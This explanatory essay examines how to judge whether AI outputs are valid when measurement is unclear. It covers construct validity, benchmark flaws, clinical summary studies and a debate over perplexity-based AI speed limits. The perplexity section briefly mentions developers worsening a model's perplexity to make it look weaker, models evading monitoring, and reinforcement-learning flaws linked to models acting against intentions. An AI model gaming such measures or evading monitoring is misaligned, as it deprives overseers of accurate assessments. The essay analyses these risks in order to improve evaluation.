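# Judging whether an AI system's results are valid when it is unclear how to measure them

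## What validity means and why it can be unclear how to measure it

An AI system's results include answers, summaries, scores, decisions and finished pieces of work. A result is valid if it is right, or at least good enough, for the use that someone wants to make of it. The definition includes the use because the same result can be valid for one use and not another. For example, the same machine translation may help a tourist read a menu but be worthless in a contract dispute. People who build, buy or regulate AI systems therefore need a way to find out whether the results are valid for the intended use. Sometimes this is easy. A post office can test a program that reads postcodes by comparing a few thousand of its readings with the envelopes and counting the errors. For a system that writes, advises or plans, it is often unclear what to count.

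"Validity" can refer to a result or to a measure, which is any test, score or rating that stands in for the quality of interest. A result is valid if it is right for its use, and a measure is valid if it supports the claim that people draw from it. Good results can score badly on a poor measure. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a cancer-care app, in which an AI model turns the symptoms, medicines and vital signs that patients log into summaries for clinicians. The researchers, who work for the app's maker, had a second AI model grade 103 summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for completeness varied more than those for any other quality, and some were zero. The researchers read the low-scoring summaries and found that the main cause was the failure to repeat the patient's name after the first sentence,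 rather than the omission of clinical facts, as it had first appeared.

An error at any of several steps can leave a claim unsupported by its test. According to Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, evaluators usually choose a target, turn it into something observable, measure that, and judge the result against a standard of what counts as good or safe enough. Only the third step is measurement in the ordinary sense. The others are decisions, and even a flawless measurement can't correct a bad decision.

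### The standard definitions

The usual definitions come from international standards, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts them in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other characteristics of a trustworthy system. Validation is confirmation by "objective evidence" that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". Accuracy is the closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

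Under these definitions, nobody can validate a system until somebody has stated the requirements, or measure its accuracy without a value to compare its results with. That value is usually a reference answer, often called ground truth, which evaluators treat as correct when they score results. For a postcode, the reference answer is the postcode itself. In other cases, a value is "accepted as being true" only because a person has accepted it.

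NIST's definition of reliability applies to the AI system. A measure can also be reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same reading, whether or not that reading is correct. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is reliable in this sense.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is reliable but, for one common claim, invalid. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. This one has 500 tasks, all real issues from open-source software projects. A model proposes a patch (a change to the code) and an automated grader runs tests on it. Barring a technical fault, repeating the tests on the same patch gives the same verdict. The invalid claim is that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of such issues in real life. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that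 evaluates AI models, had four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project's code) review 296 AI-written patches without knowing their origin. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled its scores to that figure. Even after this correction, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

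The score was a sound measure of how many tests passed, but it was misleading about how much work was accepted. METR rightly draws no conclusion about the limits of AI from this, because the models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and each had one attempt, without the feedback that a human contributor normally gets.

### The record summariser

Suppose a hospital has bought a record summariser, an AI system that reads a patient's whole record before an appointment and writes a 250-word summary for the doctor. The record contains some 6,000 words of notes, letters, test results and prescriptions. The hospital and these numbers are invented for illustration, but the need is real. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes how the free text in a record can run to thousands of words, reading it before a consultation is slow, and staff can miss relevant documents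 even with a search function.

The supplier of the invented system reports that 92% of the summaries in its own test were acceptable. The hospital's managers have this measure, but their question is about the results themselves, namely whether doctors can rely on the summaries.

### Six reasons why the method can be unclear

The hospital can check a summary by comparing it with a reference summary, but **no record has a single right summary**. One good doctor would open with the patient's diabetes and list the medicines, while another would open with last month's fall. Comparison with one reference can therefore give misleading scores. Suppose the reference contains the sentence "The patient stopped warfarin in March." A summary with "The patient started warfarin in March" shares five of the six words but reports the opposite. "She came off her blood thinner last spring" shares none and is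 correct. Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of 30 real patient records in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. Physicians wrote a reference summary for each record, six AI models wrote 180 summaries in total, and experts rated the models' summaries. Scores for word overlap with the reference matched the experts' ratings poorly. Vasilev and colleagues had expected this because such scores measure only similarity to one of many acceptable summaries.

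Sometimes a right answer exists, but **it comes only later**. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that uses AI to find drugs, gave the first patient in a large trial a dose of rentosertib. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and AI helped find both the molecule and its target in the body. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Clinical Research News, 2026) reports that the company says it has taken 9 to 18 months to get from nothing to a drug candidate. The trial meant to show whether rentosertib works needs 320 patients and runs for 52 weeks, so even the first patient cannot finish before September 2027. Insilico Medicine reported that in a smaller trial, patients on the 60 mg daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more on average after 12 weeks. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show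 how patients fare after a year.

The record summariser has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If it leaves out a test result showing poor kidney function, the doctor may prescribe the wrong dose and not learn of it for six weeks, or ever, if the patient goes elsewhere. By the time the doctor finds out, the supplier may have replaced the model, so the finding would apply to a system the hospital no longer uses.

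**Checking may also take more time or skill than the checker has.** A doctor who wants to know what a summary left out has to read the record. If that takes 25 minutes and the hospital has 300 appointments a day (both figures invented), a full check takes 125 hours of doctors' time daily and wipes out the saving that justified the purchase. Benchmarks also take a lot of work to check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) said that the benchmark was contaminated, meaning that its tasks had leaked into models' training data, and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI then audited the successor in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the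 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Few buyers could carry out such a check on a test they merely want to consult.

Competence is the harder half of the problem. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents against scientists' published code. While preparing the test, reviewers found bugs in that code that qualified peer reviewers had missed, so some of the reference answers were wrong. Software testers call a version of this the test oracle problem.

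Even if the hospital could pay for every check, it would still have to tell the checkers what to look for, and **the quality may have no agreed definition**. "Usefulness" is a concept, meaning a quality that nobody can observe directly, so somebody has to choose observable signs of it. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's centre for AI standards, that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured.

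The choice of measure can change whether an AI system's results seem good. In April 2025, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a physician and the other by an AI model, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that both had a median total of 14 out of 15 points for completeness, correctness and conciseness combined. The AI summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences offset each other in the total. Yet the reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI model's. Whether the AI summaries were as good depends on whether "good" means the total score or the reviewers' trust, and rereading the same pairs will not settle which it should mean. The answer changes again if a good summary has to convey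 what matters to the patient as a person. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports that AI summaries fell notably short of the best human ones on that standard, in contrast to earlier work on biomedical content.

Even a detailed definition contains choices that others could dispute. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026) reduced 43 criteria to 12 items and gave more weight to those that experts had rated as important and had agreed about. The resulting weights are defensible but a little odd, because spelling and grammar make up almost as much of the maximum score (7.5%) as medication (8.2%).

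The same study shows that qualified judges disagree even when they use the same list. Five physicians used it to rate 20 discharge summaries, all written by human doctors, and their average scores ranged from 74.8% to 87.3%. The two general practitioners, each with more than 15 years' experience of such documents, averaged 76.9% and 87.3%. If a hospital had set the pass mark at 80%, the average summary would have passed with two of the five physicians and failed with three. Bentheim and colleagues gave the raters written instructions but no joint training, so joint training might reduce the spread. Some disagreement may remain, though, because a general practitioner who takes over a patient and a hospital specialist may want different things from the same summary.

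Finally, **conditions in the test differ from those in use**. The supplier of the record summariser may have tested it on complete, typed records. The hospital's records include scanned letters, gaps and duplicate entries, and its hurried doctors read only the first three lines of a summary. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, and NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. A less obvious difference arises when a test presents the stages of a task separately. Horstmann and colleagues divided the analysis of an experiment on flies into seven stages, from tracking the animals on video to the final statistics. AI agents solved several stages when given them one at a time, but often failed at those same stages when they had to carry out the whole analysis, even though the scoring for most of these stages did not count earlier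 errors against them. Agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.6 passed the final statistical comparison on its own, but no agent passed it in the full analysis.

The use of AI can also change the conditions a system works under after it has been tested. Once doctors also let AI write their notes, the summariser works from longer notes, some with unconfirmed diagnoses. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies this by planting a diagnosis in the notes and looking for it in the summaries AI models produce from them.

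### What more money or time would change

When checking is expensive, a hospital with enough money can pay doctors to read the records and check as large a sample of summaries as it likes. When answers come late, the hospital has to wait, and money helps little because a 52-week trial takes 52 weeks. The hospital can also narrow the gap between test and use by trying the summariser on its own records, with its own doctors, in its own clinics. It will have to keep paying for this work, because the gap will open again whenever the patients, the staff or the model change.

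There is no single right summary of a record, so spending more money won't produce one. It also won't settle what "useful" means, which somebody has to decide and then defend. It can buy more competent checking only if more competent checkers exist. Training and clearer instructions can remove disagreement that comes from carelessness or misreading, but not disagreement that comes from doctors having different needs.

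More measuring can even make matters worse, because it can make a wrong result look more trustworthy. Suppose that each reading equals the true value plus a fixed error *b* plus random noise with standard deviation *σ*. Averaging *n* independent readings shrinks the noise to *σ*/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. In another invented example, the summariser deserves 80 points out of 100, the hospital's measure reads 8 points too high, and the noise is 10 points. A single reading could be nearly 20 points away from 88, so few people would put much faith in it. The average of 100 readings will almost certainly fall within two or three points of 88. This average is more reliable, which gives people less reason to doubt it, but it is still about 8 points too high. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI models that grade school essays, found in practice that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".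 The models' scores were precise but wrong, and each model erred in its own direction.

People who have to judge AI results without a clear way to measure them have taken several approaches. Some want to define the quality before testing for it. Others take experts' judgement as the standard, or use AI graders, which can read every summary at little cost. Others work without a right answer and check properties that any right answer would have, for instance that a summary's diagnosis should not change when the letters in the record are reordered. Some would measure what happens to patients and their doctors once the summaries are in use.

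## Defining the concept before testing for it

The hospital may be having difficulty because nobody has said what "useful" means. Its managers could count shared words, ask doctors for a rating or have an AI model score the summaries. Each method measures something different, and the managers haven't decided which they want to know. If so, choosing a method becomes a practical problem once somebody defines "useful".

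*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI evaluators should define a concept before testing for it. It points out that social scientists have measured ideology, democracy and media bias for more than fifty years, although nobody can observe these directly and people disagree about what the words mean. AI evaluators, by contrast, often build a test without first defining what it should measure. MATH, a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, was designed with problem-solving in mind, while FrontierMath was designed with an interest in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, we can't tell which score describes its mathematical reasoning without defining the term.

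When the makers of a test leave a concept undefined, whoever does the scoring has to define it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping by language models. Their makers gave only broad definitions and relied on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One crowdworker might count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype, and another might not. The score then mixes several concepts in unknown proportions.

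### From psychological tests to AI evaluation

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to test personality. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published a founding paper on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. They held that a concept gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of links to other concepts and to things people can observe. Suppose psychologists believe that anxiety disturbs sleep. People who score high on an anxiety test should then sleep worse, and if they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, quote Cronbach and Meehl's warning that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can support one conclusion but not another.

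The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1987 that the consequences of using a test are part of its validity, and later treated every kind of validity as a part of construct validity. Some specialists objected, including Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who wrote in 2007 that a single category hides the difference between a test that has to support a theory and one that only has to help people make good decisions. Two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier, had already described four levels that lead from a vague idea to a score. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this tradition into computer science in 2021. *Position*, which they both co-wrote, adapts the four levels to AI.

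### A useful summary at four levels

The first level is the **background concept**, which is everything people mean by a word. At the hospital, a cardiologist calls a summary useful if it gives the latest heart tests, and a nurse calls it useful if it lists the allergies. A manager wants it to save time, and a patient may want it to mention that she is afraid of needles.

The hospital then has to narrow these meanings to an explicit definition, the **systematized concept**, in a process Wallach and colleagues call systematization. It might start by defining a summary as useful if a doctor who has never met the patient can run the appointment as well with the summary as with the whole record. That is still too vague to measure, so the definition also needs indicators, which are things somebody can observe and count, and a rule for combining them. In their example of text that demeans social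 groups, Wallach and colleagues use particular patterns of language as indicators, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and add up how often each occurs.

The hospital might choose two indicators. One is the number of facts missing from the summary that would change what the doctor asks, prescribes or orders at that appointment. The other is the number of statements in the summary that the record contradicts or does not support. A summary counts as useful only if both numbers are zero. Adding separate scores for completeness and brevity would be a worse rule here, because a summary's brevity could then make up for a missing allergy. In the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries, differences in completeness and conciseness cancelled out in this way.

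This definition leaves out the manager's wish to save time. It also leaves out the patient's fear of needles, unless that fear would change what the doctor does. The patient and the manager can see this and object before anyone has written a scoring guide. Wallach and colleagues think this is a main advantage of separating the definition from the test, since patients and nurses can argue about a definition but can do little with a scoring program.

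The hospital then builds its **measurement instruments**, a step called operationalization. These instruments include the judges, their written instructions and the scoring rules. Two doctors might read each record without seeing the summary and list the facts that matter for the appointment. A third would compare the lists with the summary. The instructions would need examples and counterexamples, and the hospital would test them on a few records to find where the doctors interpret them differently.

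The last step before the results is application, in which the hospital uses the instruments on a sample. It has to state which appointments it wants to draw conclusions about and how it will choose a sample from them. Suppose it picks 200 first appointments at random and finds that 24 summaries lack an important fact and 9 contain a false or unsupported statement. If 3 summaries have both faults, the other 170, or 85%, are useful, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. These figures are the **measurements**, the fourth level. They do not contradict the supplier's 92%, because the supplier measured the share of summaries that were "acceptable", using other records and a standard it did not state.

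Wallach and colleagues concede that their approach takes a lot of work, but reply that any improvement on current practice would too. At the hospital, most of the work is reading records, which any serious check would require. If a doctor needs 25 minutes to read a record, as in the earlier example, two doctors who each read 200 records need about 167 hours in total. Writing the definition might take a few meetings. Skipping them would save little time and might waste the 167 hours on the wrong question.

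The objection about delay is harder to answer, because the supplier may replace the model while the doctors are still reading its summaries. The hospital can keep the definition and instructions for the next model, but doctors will have to read the new summaries, and the hospital may need to check the instruments again if those summaries look very different.

### Seven kinds of evidence

The fourth process, interrogation, checks whether the measurements mean what the hospital thinks they mean. There is no list of truly useful summaries to compare them with, so the evidence has to be indirect. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds, and the table applies each to the hospital's measure.

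| Kind of validity | Question | Example of a failure | What the failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and instruments look reasonable? | A pharmacist notices that the instructions never mention allergies. | There may be an obvious gap, but this is one person's impression. |
| Content | Does the definition cover the main parts of the concept, and do the instruments match it? | The scoring spreadsheet ignores false statements. | Here the instrument is faulty. If the definition had left them out, the definition would be. |
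| Convergent | Do the readings resemble those from trusted measures of the same or a similar concept? | Summaries that pass do badly on an established checklist. | The definition or the instrument is wrong, or the checklist measures something else. |
| Discriminant | Do the readings differ from measures of other concepts? | Nearly all fluent summaries pass and nearly all clumsy ones fail. | The doctors may be judging style. |
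| Hypothesis | Do the readings confirm what people already know about the concept? | Summaries of long, tangled records pass as often as those of simple ones. | The measure may miss the errors that make long records hard. |
| Predictive | Do the readings predict related events that the indicators do not count? | Doctors reopen the full record equally often after good and bad summaries. | The score may have little to do with what doctors need. |
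| Consequential | What does the measuring itself lead to? | The supplier adds every conceivable fact to avoid omissions, and doctors stop reading. | The measure does harm, even if each reading is accurate. |

Content validity covers more than the table shows. People may contest the concept itself. The indicators may omit part of the concept or include something outside it, and the rule for combining them may be wrong. In the example of demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues imagine people with disabilities pointing out that the definition overlooks the common pattern of calling them "inspirational". An engineer reading the code would be unlikely to notice this omission.

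When a convergent, discriminant, hypothesis or predictive check fails, it is often unclear whether the problem is the definition or the instrument. Wallach and colleagues suggest trying a second instrument built on the same definition. If the hospital's first team of doctors finds no difference between simple and tangled records but a second team with better instructions does, the first team's instructions were probably the problem. If neither team finds a difference, the definition may be flawed, although what everybody believed about tangled records may also be wrong.

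Some of these failures have occurred in real benchmarks. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which scores for mathematical reasoning rose and fell with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data. Reasoning ability should not depend on how common those numbers were, so the scores partly measured familiarity with them.

Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence makes a measure "sufficiently valid". They ask only for a higher standard when more is at stake, and for a clear account of the definition, the instruments and the checks. This is a limitation, because two hospitals could carry out all seven checks, get the same results and still reach opposite decisions about whether to trust the measure. But they would be able to say where they disagree, which they could not do with only a score of 92%.

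### How much a claim needs

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Suppose an AI system solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert would need much more additional evidence than the claim that it can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook.

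Salaudeen and colleagues start by asking whether the claim is about something observable, such as accuracy on textbook problems, or about a concept, such as reasoning. If evaluators have measured exactly what they are making a claim about, they mainly need to show that the test covers the relevant material and that the result holds in other conditions. If they have measured one observable thing but are making a claim about another, they also need to show that the first predicts the second. A claim about a concept needs the most evidence. Evaluators have to show that the scores have the internal structure the concept implies, agree with other measures of it, and do not simply follow something else, such as memory. Ideally they would also have what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, but Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI research still lacks one.

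They apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts do much better on them than non-experts, so a high score is fair evidence that a system can answer questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the system can answer scientific questions in other formats, and weaker still that it has a general ability to reason, though developers have used it to support that claim.

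The supplier's 92% may well show that its testers would accept about nine in ten further summaries of similar records. It is weaker evidence of what the hospital's own doctors would accept, and it cannot show that they can rely on the summaries. Wallach and colleagues start from the concept and work towards a test. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow people to start from an existing test and ask which narrower claims it can support, as a buyer who did not design the test usually has to do. Salaudeen and colleagues also have some sympathy for Lissitz and Samuelsen's view that a test may be good enough for a decision if it predicts well, even when nobody can say exactly what it measures.

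### What the makers of 445 benchmarks defined

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the makers of benchmarks define and defend what they measure. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model screened the titles and abstracts to leave 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. When the researchers checked the screening by hand on 50 articles, they found it had wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged in the review.

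One reviewer answered a list of questions about each article, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories. Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the concept they set out to measure. Among those definitions, 47.8% (from about 37% of all the articles) were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. The raw tallies in the appendix differ a little and put contested concepts slightly ahead of agreed ones, so the evidence supports only "about half of the definitions". Evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its concept appeared in 53.4% of the articles, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

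The review also found that 27.0% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam. Because students sit it without a calculator, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle awkward numbers, even if "solving mathematics problems" is a good definition of the ability being tested.

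These shares are less solid than they look. To see whether reviewers agreed, Bean and colleagues had two people code 46 of the articles independently. They report a score that corrects for lucky agreement. If two reviewers agree on a proportion *P* of the articles and each question has *k* possible answers, the score is

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than random guessing would produce. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues fairly call moderate. But on whether an article had defined its concept at all, the reviewers agreed on only 53.7% of the articles. With two possible answers, κ is 2 × 0.537 − 1, or about 0.07. They did little better than two people tossing coins. On whether the concept was contested the score was 0.317, and on whether the authors had assessed their benchmark's validity it was 0.305.

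The figure of 78.2% therefore depends heavily on who read which article, and stricter reviewers might have reported a much lower one. The finding also counts against the view that definitions will clear up disagreement, because experts with written instructions could not agree on whether a definition was there. A partial defence is that the reviewers had to say whether the concept was "explicitly defined", and they apparently differed about how precise a definition has to be. Their question needed the same care that Bean and colleagues recommend to benchmark makers. The broader conclusion, that many benchmarks rest on concepts nobody has clearly defined, does not depend on the exact percentage.

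### Estimating an ability from many tests

Every benchmark has faults, so researchers may do better to combine results from many and use them to estimate the underlying ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis by one of Bean's co-authors, proposes a way to do this.

When people who do well on one verbal test also tend to do well on others, psychologists can use a latent factor model to explain the pattern by a hidden factor, which they may call verbal ability. This method is harder to apply to language models than to people because larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the strongest hidden factor is little more than size. Similarly, if a researcher gave children of all ages a reading test and measured their feet, reading scores and foot size would rise together, and the factor behind both would be age.

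Computer scientists have tried another method based on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. One version reduces many benchmark scores to a few numbers and uses these to predict performance on new tasks. According to Kearns, the main number again mostly reflects size, and the method treats every score as exact, so it also fits the errors in the scores.

Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two. In simplified form, for a single ability,

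ability = *a* + *b* × log(size) + *u*

score on test *j* = *λⱼ* × ability + *eⱼ*.

In the first line, ability depends on size and on *u*, which allows one model to be better than another of the same size. In the second, ability affects each score to a different degree, *λⱼ*, and the error *eⱼ* includes the faults of the test. Kearns fitted the full model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The full model described the data better than the latent factor model, after allowing for complexity, and no longer produced a dominant factor that stood for size. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method.

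This is good evidence about whether several tests measure something in common. It cannot show that the common factor is what people mean by "reasoning", since somebody still has to look at the tests and name the factor. The method also needs scores from many models on many tests, so it may help a regulator who compares models but not a hospital with one summariser and one disputed percentage.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

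Two AI companies are currently in dispute over a measure that is very precise, although the concept behind it is not. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits a week later, with safeguards before each step up.

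Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call the pretraining loss.

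OpenAI measured its models' loss on a set of its own internal source code, according to the German site KIberblick in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, overfeed.news reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The measure needs no raters, and Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

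The measure could stand for the quality of pretraining, for what the finished system can do, or for how hard that system would be to control. OpenAI measured something close to the first. A safety limit is meant to address the third. In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, a claim about the third is far from what was measured, so it needs much more evidence.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code through rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5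 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

If the concept is what finished systems can do, the measure lacks what Wallach and colleagues call content validity, because it leaves out a large part of the concept, and convergent validity, because it disagrees with another measure of the concept. The evidence for the second failure is only as strong as the combined score, which needs its own justification. But OpenAI's own history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although almost three years of progress separate the two models.

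Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that it must be possible to build extremely capable models that never use the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

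Even without any cheating, perplexity and accuracy can rank models differently. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes when this happens. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens at every step. The first is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 70%, so its perplexity is about 1.7. The second is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99%, so its mistakes raise its perplexity to about 2.0. The second model is more accurate but has the worse perplexity because it is overconfident. This example shows that ranking by perplexity can go wrong, but not how often it does among real models.

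The third drawback is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. So a limit on perplexity might increase the danger it was supposed to contain, even if every developer measured perplexity honestly.

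The measure itself also has problems. Mowshowitz notes that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and would be content at first to compare models from the same company.

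Pachocki anticipated much of the criticism. According to Larsen and colleagues, the original proposal acknowledges that companies are difficult to compare, that perplexity is far removed from tests people could act on, that it neglects progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. The proposal also mentions "other measurements", so it would be unfair to judge perplexity as if OpenAI had wanted to use it alone. Larsen and colleagues think that a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI development, and that it could be part of a better system.

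The evidence supports using perplexity to follow one company's progress in pretraining if the company keeps the test text and method the same, but not using it alone to decide when AI has become too capable to monitor. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to what a safety limit is for, but they are harder to define, and the companies would have to agree on definitions before they could agree on a numerical limit.

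## Taking expert judgement as the standard

The hospital's definition of a useful summary relies on doctors at every step. A manager might ask why the hospital needs the definition when it could just ask good doctors whether they would use the summaries. On this view, a result is valid if competent people, judging carefully, would accept it for its intended use.

Organisations already rely on expert judgement to assess human work. A consultant reads a junior doctor's letter before it goes out, an editor sends a paper to reviewers, and an engineer signs off a colleague's bridge. None of them has a complete definition of good work, yet few people doubt that experts can judge it. Anyone who demands more of an AI model's letter has to explain why the standard for the junior doctor was too low. Experts can also object to faults that nobody listed in advance, such as wording in an accurate summary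 that would frighten the patient.

Expert judges can also test AI on work that benchmarks leave out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. All three work at Epoch AI, a research group that follows progress in AI. An earlier Epoch AI article, *How close is AI to taking my job*, proposed that people try AI on tasks they regularly do at work and judge the results themselves. When the researcher Anson Ho did this, AI failed every task.

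How much an expert's acceptance proves depends on the quality being judged. If a newspaper wants articles in its house style, the editors' acceptance largely settles whether an article has it. But if a summary gives a dose of 50 mg and the prescription is for 5 mg, the summary is wrong even if ten doctors accept it. Their acceptance is only evidence that the dose is right, and poor evidence unless they looked at the prescription. Most results have qualities of both kinds, so it matters a lot how the experts judge them.

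### Blind comparison with human work

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two pieces of work for the same task and picks the better one. The judge doesn't have to decide what a score of seven out of ten means. The comparison is blind if the judge doesn't know which piece came from a person and which came from an AI model.

OpenAI built its benchmark GDPval around this procedure. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with 14 years' experience on average. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models and by people, and explained their choices in writing.

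The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reported that the top score had risen to 74% by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro achieved it with 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore leads by 3 percentage points if ties count as successes and by 10 if they don't. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human version.

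Grading one model this way takes about a year of full-time expert work. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and each comparison takes over an hour.

The grading was also not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that experts may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Brand and Burnham say little is known about whether the experts judged as a paying customer would or went by superficial features. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when OpenAI gave it a prompt telling it to check its work, including its layout. A win rate therefore combines substance and polish in unknown proportions.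 This doesn't show that the experts were shallow, since layout is part of the job in a presentation and the prompt also asked for correct content.

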